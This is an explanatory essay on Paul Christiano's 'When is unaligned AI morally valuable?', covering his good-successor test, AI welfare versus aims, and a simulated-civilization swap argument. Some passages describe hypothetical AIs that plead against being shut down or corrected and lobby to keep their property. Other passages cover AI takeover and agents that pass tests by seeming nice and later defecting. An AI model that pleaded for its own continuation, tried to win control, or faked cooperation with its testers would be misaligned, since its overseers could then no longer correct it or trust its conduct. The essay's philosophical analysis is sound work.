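# Paul Christiano's "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?" and its criteria for good successors

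## The question Christiano asked and his test for a good successor

"When is unaligned AI morally valuable?" is a May 2018 essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. It concerns a future in which AI systems spread through the universe and achieve their goals. Christiano asked which of those systems people could be glad about even if the systems had aims of their own. He called such systems good successors and argued that some exist. He still preferred AI that tries to do what people want, because building it keeps humanity's choices open.

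Christiano worked at OpenAI when he wrote the essay. He had joined to research alignment after finishing a doctorate in learning theory in 2017, and he eventually ran the company's language model alignment team (Filan, 2021). He left in 2021 to do more theoretical work (Fortune, 2023). Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, credits him with inventing reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of their output. He later headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, and he now heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, a decision he explained in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026).

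The essay grew out of a disagreement Christiano saw among his peers. Many people in machine learning, and in academia more widely, thought that a sufficiently sophisticated AI should perhaps be left to pursue its own goals, because it might be an improvement on humans as humans are on bacteria. People who worked on alignment mostly dismissed the idea. In a podcast interview in October 2018, Christiano said that neither camp had really engaged with how hard the moral question is. He also thought an answer could be of practical use. If alignment turned out to be too difficult, deliberately building a good successor might be a fallback, and very few people had looked into it.

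Christiano called this question his best guess for the highest-impact one in moral philosophy. One reader was surprised because they had assumed that Christiano gave no work in moral philosophy a high priority. Christiano replied that this made it easier for any particular question to top the list. Another reader suggested that he ranked it first because the question of which AI to hand the world to, unlike most moral questions, can't wait until after people have solved alignment.

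Christiano saw two different ways a universe full of successful AI systems could be good. The systems might want what we want, so that their success is also ours. Or they might want other things and flourish, and we might be happy for them anyway. He spent most of his working time on getting AI to want what we want, but the essay is about the second possibility.

He also mostly set aside what would happen to people on Earth and asked whether we would appreciate what an AI did with all the other stars and galaxies. This focus follows from his starting point, which he described in the interview as a broadly utilitarian concern for very large future populations. From there he looked for present-day events that could change the long-run course of civilization, and he identified extinction and a lasting change in what the most powerful agents are trying to achieve. He thought the handover from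 humans to AI was the most likely way for the second to happen. One odd consequence of his focus is that an AI that treated present-day people poorly could still do well by his standard, while one that left Earth alone as a pleasant reserve and wasted everything else would do badly.

### What "unaligned" means here

The month before, in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano (2018) had defined an AI A as aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." His model is a human assistant who is trying as hard as they can to help. Such an assistant may misunderstand an instruction, miss a side effect, or not know some of H's preferences and still be aligned, because the word describes their motives, not their knowledge or ability.

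In Christiano's example, an AI goes to the shop to buy apples for H because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges. Philosophers distinguish two readings of the claim that the AI is trying to do what H wants. On the *de dicto* reading, the claim is true because the AI's aim is to do "whatever H wants". On the *de re* reading, the claim is false because the AI is trying to buy apples, which is not what H wants. Christiano chose the *de dicto* reading, so he counts this AI as aligned. It would also be trying to learn H's tastes, for instance by working out whether the choice matters enough to interrupt H and ask.

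Christiano admitted that his definition of alignment was very imprecise. Nobody has a settled account of what it means for a machine to "try", and he thought "what H wants" was even more problematic. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on decision theory and AI safety, complained that the definition treated urgent problems, such as helping people understand their own values or protecting those values from manipulation by other AIs, as matters of mere competence rather than alignment.

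Because the essay defines alignment narrowly, an unaligned AI is any AI that pursues aims of its own. This includes the stock example of a machine that turns the galaxy into paperclips, but also a machine that is kinder and wiser than any human and takes no direction from us. Calling an AI unaligned therefore doesn't settle whether the future it would create is worth having, so Christiano needed a separate test for that.

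### The test

Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than take a gamble with a 90% chance that humanity builds an aligned AI and a 10% chance of human extinction.

Christiano did not assign values to the outcomes, but suppose a future with aligned AI is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0. The gamble is then worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so a good successor has to be worth more than 0.9.

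Extinction may be worth more than zero, though. One commenter pointed out that if valuable alien life could arise in the part of the universe that our descendants would otherwise reach, an expanding AI with no moral value is much worse than a nuclear war that kills everyone, because the war leaves room for the aliens. If that room is worth 0.3, the gamble is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93. The bar rises by only 0.03, since extinction has only a tenth of the weight. The change matters more for the worthless AI, which was previously equal to extinction and is now worth 0.3 less.

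A future with enough suffering could also score below 0 on this scale. A commenter with a suffering-focused ethics worried that an AI indifferent to suffering might create a great deal of it, perhaps because minds that feel pain turn out to be efficient workers. The same commenter would be content with an unaligned AI so long as it didn't add a lot of suffering to the universe, which is a far easier standard to meet than 0.9.

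A score of 1 represents whatever people would do with an aligned AI, including their mistakes. It is not the best future imaginable, so a successor could in principle score higher.

Christiano set a high bar for a good successor. In the interview, he said he wasn't excited by an unaligned AI that does half as well as humans would. He reasoned that losing half the value of the future is half as bad as extinction, so preventing it would be half as important, and a factor of two wouldn't change anyone's priorities much. He was interested in whether someone could build an unaligned AI that came close to the best achievable outcome.

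The 10% is a benchmark, not a forecast, though Christiano's forecasts have been similar or worse. Fortune quoted him in 2023 as giving a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die. If the true risk of extinction on the way to aligned AI were 40%, the real gamble would be worth only 0.6, and an AI worth 0.7 would be the better option. But that AI would still not be a good successor in Christiano's sense.

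The test also benefits from having extinction as the gamble's losing outcome. In practice, a failed attempt at alignment might well produce an unaligned AI that takes over. But if Christiano had used that outcome, people would have had to know what an unaligned AI is worth, which is the question in dispute, before they could apply the test.

### A guess of 25%

If forced to guess, Christiano would say that the prospect of AI flourishing on its own terms recovers 25% of the expected value that people would otherwise lose by building unaligned AI. On the scale above, an unaligned AI scores 0 if we count it as a total loss, and his guess raises the average for unaligned AI to 0.25. He was very unsure of this figure and said that more thought could move it down to 0% or above 90%. At the top of that range, an unaligned AI chosen without any care would be about as good a bet as the gamble in the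 test.

Christiano gave an average value of 0.25 but didn't say how the value was spread across the unaligned AIs that people might build. One in four might be worth 1 and the rest nothing, or each might be worth 0.25.

An average value of 0.25 across unaligned AIs doesn't show whether any of them would be a good successor. If a quarter of them are worth 1 and the rest are worth nothing, good successors exist, and knowing how to recognise one raises the expected value of a handover from 0.25 to 1. If every AI is worth 0.25, none is a good successor, and choosing carefully among them gains nothing.

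The figure might also reflect doubt about morality more than differences among AIs. Someone could think there is a one in four chance that people ought to be happy with practically any AI that flourishes, and a three in four chance that they ought to be happy with none. There would then be no basis for distinguishing one AI from another, but settling the moral question would still matter a lot. How far Christiano thought his estimate could move on reflection suggests that some of his uncertainty was about morality.

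Mostly, though, he talked as if the value were concentrated in some kinds of AI. In the interview he agreed that most things one might build won't be close to optimal, but he thought some very inhuman kinds of AI would be. He wanted to know what separates an AI that a good "cosmic citizen" should be happy to build from one whose success would be a tragedy. The 25% figure doesn't help answer that, since even an average of 1% could mean that one successor in every hundred is excellent.

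### Is a good successor just an aligned AI?

One reader thought the question rested on a confusion, because unaligned AI would be morally valuable exactly when it was in fact aligned. Christiano's main example of a good successor is a civilization that evolves inside a computer simulation and then takes over our world. Nobody designed it to share human values. But if you would rather give it the universe than run a 10% risk of extinction, the reader argued, surely that's because you expect its values to be roughly decent by your own standards. In that case it is aligned, whether through careful engineering or luck.

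A second reader replied by pointing to Christiano's narrow definition, which answers most of the objection. Suppose two AIs both fill a galaxy with music, one because its operators want music and the other because it loves music itself. While the operators still want music, nobody could tell the two apart by looking at the galaxy. If the operators then decide that music was a mistake, the first AI stops, because it was trying to do what they wanted, and the second keeps playing. Only the first is aligned in Christiano's sense, although the second may still be a good successor if music is a good enough use of a galaxy.

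Christiano noted that a competent aligned AI passes the test automatically, because people who put it in charge don't give up any control. It has to be competent because a well-meaning but clumsy AI might build something unaligned by accident. If people put the music lover in the example in charge instead, they do give up control, so they need to be right about the value of music.

The first reader accepted the clarification but still held that people should care whether the AI actually does what is good, and about its motives only so far as they predict that. This seems right as a claim about how to judge a finished future, which is what Christiano's own test does. But motives matter a good deal when people are still deciding what to build. An aligned AI must defer to people's wishes, including ones they haven't formed yet, while a good successor must have wishes of its own that are already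 good enough, and people need to know that before they give up control. Christiano thought that building one and building the other were separate problems, and that either might prove much easier than the other.

Some of the dispute is only about what "aligned" means. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, had earlier used the word for a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals. By that definition, a reliable good successor is aligned, and the essay's title is close to a contradiction.

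Christiano and another commenter still disagreed about how closely a successor's values would have to resemble ours. The commenter held that human values are complex and fragile, so any good successor would have to come from a process that roughly copies them, such as a rerun of evolution or an attempt at alignment that almost worked. Christiano was open to stranger candidates. He doubted that people would be satisfied just because an AI's goals overlapped with theirs. He thought the overlap probably wouldn't be large enough to matter much unless people were also glad, for its own sake, that the AI got what it wanted. He was therefore looking for an AI whose success people could welcome for its own sake. Such an AI's goals may not need to match ours, and may be unlikely to.

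Christiano's test sets how good the future must be but doesn't specify which features of an AI would make it that good, so it doesn't help to identify a good successor. One commenter suggested that, instead of asking "do I want that?" of an AI's goals, you ask whether you could imagine wanting them if only inessential facts about you were different. Suppose an AI devotes itself to patterns in magnetic fields. A person who could sense magnetic fields might well come to love such patterns, and lacking that sense looks like an inessential fact. To want a universe of paperclips and nothing else, the same person would probably have to lose their curiosity and their concern for anyone else, and it's much less clear that they would still be themselves in any way that matters.

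The difficulty now is deciding which facts are "essential", and the commenter did not claim to have a good answer. The list could be very short, perhaps only a willingness to cooperate with other civilizations on fair terms, or it could be a long catalogue of virtues, each of which an alien mind might have in a form we would barely recognise. A short list would admit far more successors. The commenter also noted that the criterion might rely too much on human imagination, since some successors could seem good even though no one can imagine wanting what they want.

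## Why a conscious AI is not automatically a good successor

Christiano distinguished two questions about an AI. The first is whether it is a moral patient, meaning a being whose welfare matters for its own sake. The second is whether its aims are worth satisfying, so that the universe is better when the AI succeeds. If an AI can suffer and enjoy itself, its life matters, but he thought that concluding from this that it should inherit the future confuses the two questions. He suspected that they are related in a complicated way, though for the long-run future he mostly cared about the AI's aims.

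Christiano worried that compassionate people would argue for the welfare of AIs and, without noticing, also argue for letting AIs do whatever they choose. He thought people could disagree about whether to settle for whichever AI we can build today even if both sides wanted a universe eventually full of AIs with good lives.

### Four kinds of AI

An AI that wants to turn every star system into paperclips might feel real satisfaction with each paperclip it makes. It would be wrong to torture this AI, and it might be kind to give it a workshop. But giving it a galaxy would be a waste, because the galaxy would then contain little besides paperclips and one contented mind.

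A gardener AI with no conscious experience could be an excellent successor if it wanted to fill planets with creatures who love, learn and enjoy themselves. Switching it off couldn't hurt the gardener, but the creatures would lose a lot.

The members of the simulated civilization that Christiano used as his main example would probably have both properties. They could suffer, and if they are much like us, they may also want good things. An automated company that feels nothing and buys up the asteroid belt to raise its profits has neither.

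The value of the paperclip maker's own happiness depends on what share of its resources it uses for its mind. Suppose it uses a thousandth of the energy it controls to think and the rest to make wire, whereas humans with an aligned AI would have used nearly all of that energy to support lives as happy as the paperclip maker's. If that human future is worth 1, the paperclip maker's happiness is worth about 0.001.

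The distinction between welfare and aims is clearest for a hedonist, who thinks that how well a life goes depends only on how it feels. On a preference view, a being does well when it gets what it wants, so refusing the paperclip maker its galaxy reduces its welfare. In the October 2018 80,000 Hours interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, the host Rob Wiblin wondered whether he and Christiano differed on this point. Christiano said they did not, and held that someone can care about the welfare of AIs and still think it a terrible mistake to create them or to give them more say over the world.

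Even if satisfying preferences is morally valuable, the paperclip maker's preference is only one among many, and it competes with everyone else's plans for the galaxy. The preferences of a trillion paperclip makers would be much harder to outweigh, and Christiano advised thinking about this before creating them. He said that adding new agents who want roughly what existing agents want could be great, but that adding a mass of agents who want something very different could cause needless conflict and suffering.

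### Whether to start from consciousness

A commenter on the essay agreed that the question of successors was important and proposed starting with the problem of consciousness. A better theory of consciousness would help people estimate how much experience each possible future contains and whether it is pleasant or unpleasant.

Christiano replied that the preferences of the AI people build seem far more important than its experience. Suppose an AI wants a certain kind of object to exist, and the objects turn out to be conscious and to enjoy themselves. He still didn't expect this to produce enough valuable experience to matter much, because nobody would be optimizing for it. The AI would make the objects to suit its own purpose and would have no reason to make them happier.

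The commenter accepted that an AI's preferences would have the larger influence but doubted that an AI with clear preferences would always be in charge. Artificial creatures with inconsistent wants but valuable lives might take over instead, and social or evolutionary pressures might shape the future more than any agent's plan.

Our own evolution gives the commenter some support, since natural selection favours whatever reproduces and still produced creatures who enjoy music and one another's company. Christiano's forecasts also allow for a future that nobody steers. In 2018 he expected powerful AI to spread through many firms and countries instead of emerging in one place. In the 2023 interview *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Patel asked him what a good future would look like, and he described a long period of economic and military competition in which AIs do most of the work.

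But a fearful, hungry animal can leave as many offspring as a happy one, so competition need not favor happiness. An undirected future could easily be worth more than nothing and still be worth much less than the 0.9 that a good successor needs. The commenter's point is therefore more relevant to Christiano's guess of 25%, which is an average over unaligned AIs, than to his search for an AI that people could trust with everything.

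Large amounts of suffering may also arise without anyone intending it. The commenter with a suffering-focused ethics gave an evolutionary reason for this worry. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour, so it may be the simplest way to do so. Humans also evolved empathy, which restrains them a little, but an AI with no rivals or partners might never have needed it. An AI might run enormous numbers of programs that suffer if very simple ones can, but perhaps only a few if suffering requires a particular kind of self-model.

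Nobody can settle that without the theory of consciousness that the first commenter asked for. The gardener AI needs such a theory too, since a mistake about which creatures have experience could lead it to fill its planets with creatures that seem conscious but aren't. So Christiano seems right that an AI's aims matter more than its feelings, but people need to understand consciousness to judge whether those aims are good. Matthew Barnett's *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* takes up the separate dispute over whether unaligned AIs would be conscious.

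### Children and PepsiCo

Christiano thought it just as accurate to compare AIs with the corporations we create as with the children we raise. He believed the comparison with children explains why many people instinctively wish our AI descendants well in anything they do. These people accept that an AI that only wanted to make paperclips would be a bad successor, but they don't think a real AI would want anything so dull. Christiano found it as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through space and maximizing profit as to imagine, like the optimists, our automated children spreading through space and making some strange new kind of art.

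The goal might not even be profit any more. Suppose a company trains its AI to raise the balance of an account. The AI may still be raising the balance long after there are no customers left and the money can't be used to buy anything.

Christiano allowed that PepsiCo's profit might be valuable in itself and that people might never build AIs that resemble companies, but he thought neither was obvious. He called the comparisons of AI to children and to corporations wildly inaccurate, and said that no crude analogy could resolve the matter. Both comparisons presuppose an answer, because parents already expect to be glad for their children, while hardly anyone expects to feel that way about PepsiCo.

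Another version of the comparison with children is about fairness. We would have resented ancestors who went to great lengths to impose their values on the whole future, so perhaps we shouldn't do that to AIs. Wiblin wasn't persuaded. He said that people 500 years ago were built much as we are and mainly had less information and less time to think about what they wanted, whereas an AI might have a completely different design. Christiano also gave the analogy little weight. In 2023 he pointed out that people more or less understand how one generation raises the next, and have many views about what makes it go well, but have no such experience with AI.

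One reader of the essay doubted that even biological descent counts for much, arguing that our descendants in a million years might have values as ridiculous to us as making paperclips. Another reader expected the basic human wants to survive, and gave the example of a cave dweller who would be horrified to learn that we have no caves or campfires, until someone explained that houses are better shelter. The first reader replied that we differ far less from cave dwellers than we would from minds that people might one day engineer or upload.

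The first reader took this as a reason to be more relaxed about unaligned AI. The same point also weakens the argument that we should trust AIs because they are our descendants. If our biological descendants could end up with worthless aims after a million years, then descent from us guarantees little, and people have to examine a successor's aims directly.

### AI that pleads its case

An AI's manner may be a poor guide to its aims. Christiano expected that developers would soon be able to optimize systems to seem sympathetic. He could easily imagine a PepsiCo-like AI that was so much better than humans at seeming human that anyone who doubted it would look like a moral monster. He argued that if people sympathize with every AI that seems to deserve it, they lose the ability to steer towards the ones that do.

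Christiano described this scenario in more detail to 80,000 Hours. In it, developers train many AIs to be persuasive and personable. The AIs want "random garbage", but they make moving pleas against being killed or having human values forced on them. They also control property, perhaps through companies that run without people, and ask to keep it.

Some people find this absurd, since a machine has no legal right to own anything and humans could take its assets. Wiblin thought they probably would. Christiano replied that it would be concerning enough if AIs obtained the rights corporations already have. But corporations ultimately belong to people and can't plead eloquently for themselves, whereas an AI could, and nobody would be sure it was wrong. By then AIs might be doing a large share of the world's work, and they would be the most effective lobbyists for their own cause.

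Wiblin said that he wants pigs to have good lives but wouldn't give them a large share of the economy to run as they like. Christiano thought few people would reason this way about AI, because most tie moral concern closely to liberty and self-determination. Once they accept that a being matters, they also want it to run its own affairs. He expected public debate to be reduced to general approval or disapproval. Wiblin suggested that people might go on owning AIs but treat them humanely, and admitted that this sounded bad out loud.

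The pig comparison is weaker than it looks, as Wiblin himself noted. People are confident that they have better values than pigs, but they may have less reason to be confident that they have better values than an AI. Refusing to give AIs authority therefore requires some evidence about what they want.

Christiano described these as 40% views, not 80% views, and thought the subject mattered less than the details of making alignment work. He mainly hoped people would look for the correct answer before the issue became emotionally or politically charged.

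The public doesn't seem to have reached the point Christiano feared. In *Carl Shulman on the moral status of current and future AI systems*, the researcher Carl Shulman describes the general public and most philosophers as quite dismissive of the idea that current AIs have desires that matter. This is his impression, not a poll result, and it concerns systems he calls primitive. He also imagines an AI that could live Wiblin's life, with a robot body, his friends and his podcast, and every appearance of his emotions. Christiano's warning is about AIs of that kind, so today's indifference is only weak evidence against it.

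Anthropic is less dismissive and tells its model Claude, in the constitution that sets out how Claude should behave, that Claude's moral weight is an open question. One participant in the online discussion *Sympathy for the model or welfare concerns as takeover risk* objected that this amounts to telling Claude it may be selfish and unaligned, which could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. The participant seems to assume that a being with moral weight must want things for itself. But an AI could be capable of suffering and still care only about helping others, just as the paperclip maker could be happy and have worthless aims.

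Another participant worried that if AIs believe they have moral weight and talk to hundreds of millions of people a day, the tone of those conversations might gradually lead society to give them a say in the world. This is a guess about public opinion, but it would make Christiano's scenario easier to reach, because no AI would have to scheme, beg or otherwise try to bring it about.

### The risk of cruelty

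Christiano granted that people could also make the opposite mistake. Humans can be terrible to creatures that deserve sympathy, and in the interview he gave their treatment of animals as an example. He expected that some AIs would eventually be moral patients. He recommended studying the nature of the AIs people build and acting compassionately while in doubt. People could follow this advice by avoiding treatment that might hurt an AI, without giving it any property or power.

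Bradley and Saad (2024) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that the dangers of unaligned AI and mistreated AI interact, and that avoiding both would be extremely hard if people create AIs that merit moral consideration. Patel raised a similar worry with Christiano. Alignment researchers hope to read an AI's mind and modify it precisely, and Patel said that this level of control over humans would be "beyond totalitarian".

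Christiano wasn't sure that alignment research makes the situation worse. He gave the example of a society that runs billions of copies of GPT-4 (OpenAI's newest model at the time), forbids them to own property, and tampers with them whenever they displease someone. If GPT-4 is a person, that's a rough world no matter how skilled the tampering is. Alignment research could at least reveal whether an AI resents how people treat it, which its developers should want to know for their own safety and for the AI's sake.

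Christiano saw no contradiction in building AIs that help people think and are no more moral patients than a calculator. But if developers can't tell whether they are building something like that or committing an atrocity, he said, "plan A" is to stop until they understand what they're doing. He particularly disliked a middle course in which a company admits that its AIs may be persons, resolves not to be too hard on them, and then makes vast numbers of them for profit. He compared this to a slave trade.

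Patel compared AIs to members of an armed militia, who have rights even though the state can't let them overthrow it. Christiano answered that a country worried about an uprising shouldn't create another trillion people who might join it. He was unsure about research into controlling AIs that would rebel if they could, and mostly saw it as a backup in case developers were wrong about what they had built. He also didn't want to avoid the problem by handing the world to whichever AI came next.

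Stopping would be difficult because, as Christiano said in 2018, developers can't take things slowly while their competitors don't. He guessed that without this pressure the whole AI safety problem might be about a third as large. A company that paused out of concern for its AIs would lose ground to one without that concern, so stopping, his first choice, probably requires a law or an agreement among developers.

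It also requires a way to tell when they may start again. People would have to know which systems can suffer, which would take the research on consciousness that the commenter proposed in 2018. An AI's capacity to suffer already matters when people decide whether to build it and put it to work, though its aims may matter most when they later decide whether to trust it with the universe.

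## The case that some unaligned AIs would be good successors

Christiano tried to show that at least some unaligned AIs would be good successors, in response to colleagues who dismissed the idea. He first appealed to ordinary compassion, then made a much stranger argument about civilizations that trade places.

### Compassion for aliens

Christiano finds the golden rule very compelling, even when others have little to offer in return. He wants to help people in extreme poverty and animals in factory farms largely because he would want their help if their positions were reversed. It would also trouble him if the people of Earth cheated aliens from Alpha Centauri, for many of the same reasons it troubles him when one country cheats another.

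Our relationship with an unaligned AI may resemble our relationship with aliens. We have all the power because we got here first, and we could use it to avoid building any AI with aims of its own. But if alignment is difficult, we might seriously risk extinction or building an AI that nobody is happy with. Christiano thought a good cosmic citizen might prefer to hand control to an utterly alien AI.

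Unlike the AI, the people of Alpha Centauri would already exist, and it's less obvious that the golden rule covers beings nobody has made yet. Christiano had already applied the rule broadly in *The golden rule* (2014), where he traced some of his more unusual moral intuitions to treating other people's preference for coming into existence as he would treat his own. He acknowledged that the preferences of people who may never exist raise problems for this view.

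The golden rule also needs some limit on whom it covers. If you were a paperclip maker, you would want someone to give you a galaxy, so a careless reading of the rule recommends giving paperclip makers galaxies. One commenter preferred treating others as *they* would want, since other minds may not share our tastes, but that version has the same result.

Christiano's limit comes from the veil of ignorance. *Cooperation Un-Veiled* (2014) describes the problem the veil is meant to solve. If morality is an agreement among selfish people, a king has no reason to agree to it, because he gains by oppressing his subjects and almost nobody can oppress him. The philosopher John Rawls asked what people would agree to before they knew who they would be. Humanity is in the king's position when it decides whether to build an AI. Christiano told 80,000 Hours that behind the veil, you are just as likely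 to have the AI's preferences as those of the species that evolved on Earth.

That equal chance depends on the AI coming from the same range of possible civilizations as we do. If we drew two civilizations at random from that range and put one on Earth and the other in a computer, nobody behind the veil could know which would be theirs. But an AI that engineers train to increase sales doesn't come from that range. Extending the veil to cover every possible mind would give the paperclip maker a claim again. Christiano said he would find the argument extremely compelling if the situation were totally symmetrical, but he thought there were almost certainly differences in reality, which made it very confusing.

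Christiano had a weak intuition that small differences between a simulation and the real world should not matter much morally. For example, the simulated planets might be 10% smaller than real ones, the programmers might speed things up by choosing conditions that favor life, or they might simulate a smaller population over more generations.

Even a civilization from exactly the same range could turn out badly by our standards. Wiblin suggested that rerunning evolution was as likely to produce something better than us as something worse. Christiano replied that the result might be much worse by our current values.

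People who believe in objective moral facts may find this less worrying. Wiblin thought humans had probably done better than average at discovering such facts, since many other minds might not have the concept of morality. But he added that if success were extremely rare, ours would be an extraordinary coincidence, so another species should have a decent chance too. People who think morality is only what they themselves want have less reason to welcome a new species, though Christiano's second argument gives them one.

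### The swap

In Christiano's thought experiment, a civilization simulates a planet like its own and waits for evolution to produce intelligent life, restarting the simulation as often as necessary. When the simulated civilization is slightly less mature than its creators, they show it the real world and hand over control.

One reader asked how a less mature civilization could also be more powerful. Christiano answered that its members run on computers, perhaps at a thousand times our speed, so they could quickly overtake us. An ecological disaster wouldn't threaten them as it does us. They would also think about as fast as any AI they built, which should make alignment easier for them. He compared this to having efficient brain uploads (human minds copied into computers), and said that people would evolve such a civilization only if that was cheaper than uploading.

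Suppose that 100 civilizations in a very large universe all take the gamble from Christiano's test. On average, 90 of them build aligned AI and 10 die out. If 30 of the 100 care mainly about gardens, about 27 of those survive. Now suppose that all 100 swap instead, each handing its world to a simulated civilization from the same range. About 30 of the new owners care mainly about gardens, and no world is lost. Some civilizations that care about gardens hand their worlds to ones that care about music, but swaps in the other direction offset this.

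This assumes that the new owners are safe once they take over. One reader worried that they might build a dangerous AI of their own, and that Christiano hadn't considered this. If 4% of them ruin their new worlds, the swap still saves 96 out of 100, but if more than 10% do, the civilizations would have done better to gamble. Christiano said the plan only makes sense if the simulated civilization faces a lower risk than we do.

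Christiano also considered the objection that the swap could itself be a moral catastrophe, because people might rather stay in their own universe than live in an alien simulation. He was skeptical of this objection.

A more obvious problem is that some civilizations will accept a new world without giving up their own. Suppose that 50 of the 100 civilizations swap and the other 50 gamble. If the swappers hand their worlds to whichever civilization evolves in their simulations, about 25 of those worlds go to uncooperative civilizations. The uncooperative civilizations also keep 45 of their original worlds, so they end up with about 70, while the cooperative ones have only about 25. The cooperative civilizations would have kept 45 if they had gambled too.

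Christiano's solution is for the outsiders to test the simulated civilization and release it only if it is "nice", by which he means willing to give an alien simulation control rather than risk extinction. In the example, cooperative civilizations would then hold all 50 of their worlds, and uncooperative ones would hold 45. The test doesn't change the total of 95, but it prevents a transfer of worlds from cooperative civilizations to uncooperative ones. Christiano said some moral views would accept that transfer but many would not.

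*Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, an essay written partly with GPT-4, objects that the argument relies heavily on the word "nice", which is hard to define even among humans. It considers kindness, fairness and a taste for art as possible signs of niceness. But Christiano's test is narrower because it concerns one decision, so a civilization could pass while treating its own members badly. The musicians and gardeners in the example would still get back as many worlds as they gave up, though someone who objects to cruelty anywhere might add further conditions.

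If only one civilization in ten is willing to swap, the outsiders need about ten attempts to find one, so the simulations take ten times as much computation. Christiano thought the proportion otherwise made little difference. The willing civilizations exchange worlds only with each other, so each still gives up one world and gains one on average.

The outsiders may also need less computing power for each attempt. They could predict a civilization's choice by simulating many individuals and groups making important decisions, rather than simulating the whole civilization until it builds AI. Christiano imagined predicting what the modern human world would do without ever simulating a population of more than 100,000.

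The inhabitants have to believe their situation is real, or the test won't show how they would behave if it were. Christiano suggested evolving them with little compute and then moving them to a world like ours, with a convincing fossil record and sky. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* that such a world needs only enough detail that its inhabitants don't notice anything irregular. Programmers could leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and represent distant stars very roughly.

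### Why a selfish civilization might agree

A civilization that cares only about its own values could still have a reason to swap. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), it should follow the policy that would have looked best before it learned its situation. Before it knows which world it will start in or what it will value, it can expect its values to control 0.9 worlds if everyone gambles and 1 world if everyone swaps. It should therefore swap with any civilization that would do the same.

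A causal decision theorist who knows they are outside a simulation would reject this reasoning, because giving away their planet won't cause anyone in a distant galaxy to give them another. But Christiano pointed out that they have little reason to be sure they are outside. They may be taking the test inside someone else's simulation, in which case agreeing to swap could get them out.

Christiano didn't give a formula, but a simple inequality illustrates the choice. Let *p* be the probability that you are inside, and let *d* be how much a sincere decision to swap raises your chance of release. Count control of the outside world as worth 1, and let *L* be what you lose by giving up your world if you turn out to be outside. Ignoring the cost of the computers, you should agree if

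*p* × *d* > (1 − *p*) × *L*.

Suppose you are equally likely to be inside or outside. If you value the aliens' future at 0.5 and your own gamble at 0.9, then *L* is 0.4, and you should agree if *d* is above 0.4. If the aliens' future is worthless to you, *L* is 0.9 and *d* has to be above 0.9.

The test therefore has to be hard to cheat. If a civilization that secretly plans to keep its world can pass 70% of the time, sincerity raises the chance of release by at most 0.3, and even the civilization that values the aliens at 0.5 should refuse. Christiano acknowledged that the argument depends on how well the simulators can judge intentions and on whether a civilization can look nice and then defect.

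The number of simulations needed to find a partner gives some support to the even odds. If 10 of 100 outside civilizations are willing to swap and each runs ten simulations to find a partner, there are 100 simulated civilizations and 100 outside. If half are willing, each needs about two simulations, and the total is again 100. But this assumes that the willing civilizations can carry out the plan. If most can't, a civilization that is only considering it is probably outside. If *p* is 0.01, it should agree only if it would lose about 0.01 or less, so the aliens' future would have to be almost as good as the gamble.

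Christiano thought this part of his case depended more on the details of the simulation than the appeal to compassion did. He still expected it to hold if the historical record was convincing enough to fool the people inside, since we can't be sure that our own history and sky are real. He was very unsure of the right answer.

### Can anyone run the test?

One commenter pointed out that the outsiders need to know both whether a civilization is willing to hand over its world and whether it would test the civilization receiving it. If it would give control to anyone, trusting it amounts to trusting a random civilization. The same applies to its chosen successor, and to each successor after that.

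The commenter modeled civilizations as points in a network, where each link has the probability that one civilization passes control to another. The chain of transfers ends when a civilization builds aligned AI, dies out or reaches some other final outcome. PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, uses a similar model, with links between pages in place of transfers between civilizations.

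Suppose each member of a cooperative group has a 30% chance of building aligned AI, a 60% chance of passing control to another member, and a 10% chance of dying out or handing over to someone dangerous. Passing control to another member only delays the outcome, so the chance of eventually getting aligned AI is 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.1), or 75%. The commenter suggested looking for a group whose members have some chance of solving alignment, mostly hand over to each other when they fail, and are easy to recognize without a detailed simulation. They doubted this would be the best strategy.

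Christiano thought the problem could be handled simply, by releasing a civilization with a probability equal to the chance that it would run the same scheme. The commenter replied that this definition is awkward to formalize because it refers to itself, and that people know so little about how alien societies behave that predicting them might be as hard as alignment. Christiano answered that anyone able to rerun evolution could also run many experiments on the aliens and recruit some of them to explain the others.

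Another difficulty is that a perfect simulation of a civilization includes every computer the civilization uses, so the simulated civilization must have less computing power than the outsiders running the simulation. If it runs a simulation of its own, the next civilization has even less. If each had a tenth of the computing power of the one simulating it, the third simulated civilization would have a thousandth of the original computing power. A chain of perfect simulations could therefore pass control only to smaller and smaller civilizations.

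Christiano replied that the outsiders don't need to run the aliens' simulations, because they can show the aliens made-up results and watch what they do. Simulating a person who thinks they have seen the output of an enormous computation takes little more computing power than simulating the person. This seems to answer the objection about computing power, but it makes deception more important. The outsiders have to invent results that the aliens will believe, and aliens who realize what is happening could behave well until they are released.

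Repeated testing might also cause a lot of suffering, and *Philosophical Cyborg* notes that the simulated beings could add to it by running simulations of their own. If only one civilization in ten passes, each swap involves simulating nine others that fail, as well as any animals that suffer while each civilization evolves. Tests that use less computation and simulate fewer minds would reduce this suffering, but someone who gives great weight to suffering might still prefer the gamble.

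### Counting the golden rule twice

A commenter also asked whether Christiano had used the golden rule twice. Someone might value the aliens' success for its own sake because of the golden rule, and then also conclude from UDT that they should cooperate with the aliens. The commenter said that if both conclusions come from the same intuition, that person could end up too nice, or too certain that they should be nice.

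Christiano said his intuition came before any careful separation of values from decision theory. If he learned that decision theory explained the intuition, he would treat it as weaker evidence about his values, and vice versa. He added that he might endorse some double counting.

Christiano's concern for factory-farmed animals suggests that decision theory can't explain the whole intuition about aliens. Pigs can't run simulations or decide to swap, so nobody helps them as part of an exchange. Someone who helps them seems to care about them directly, and could care about aliens in the same way.

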